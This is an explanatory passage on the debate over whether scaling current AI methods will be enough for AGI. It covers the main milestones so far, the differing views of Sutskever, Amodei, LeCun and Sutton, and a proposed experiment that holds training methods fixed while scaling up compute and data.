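Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design that most language models use) in 2017, training on people's feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The essay argues that AGI may not be far away even if it needs another discovery, and that what matters is how big that discovery has to be. The last two on the list built on the transformer and took only a few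 years to arrive. Learning on the job might be another addition of that size, or it might require replacing the transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, leans toward a larger change. He said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that making models a hundred times larger would help but not transform what they can do.

"Scaling current methods" can mean very different things. If it means only training a larger network on more text, the leading companies already do more than that. If it covers any new way of training a neural network, LeCun's proposals might count as scaling too, and almost no result could disprove the claim that scaling will be enough. Amodei's version is in between, since he thinks existing methods may be enough but has people working on AI that learns on the job in case they aren't.

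To test the claim, a company would have to keep its training methods and harness fixed, increase only the computing and data, and see what the larger models could do. Patel's editing job would make a good test, because the model would have to learn one person's taste over six months with no answer key. If each larger model learned more from the same feedback, that would support Amodei. If each larger model started out as a better editor than the last but none improved on the job, Sutton would have the better explanation.
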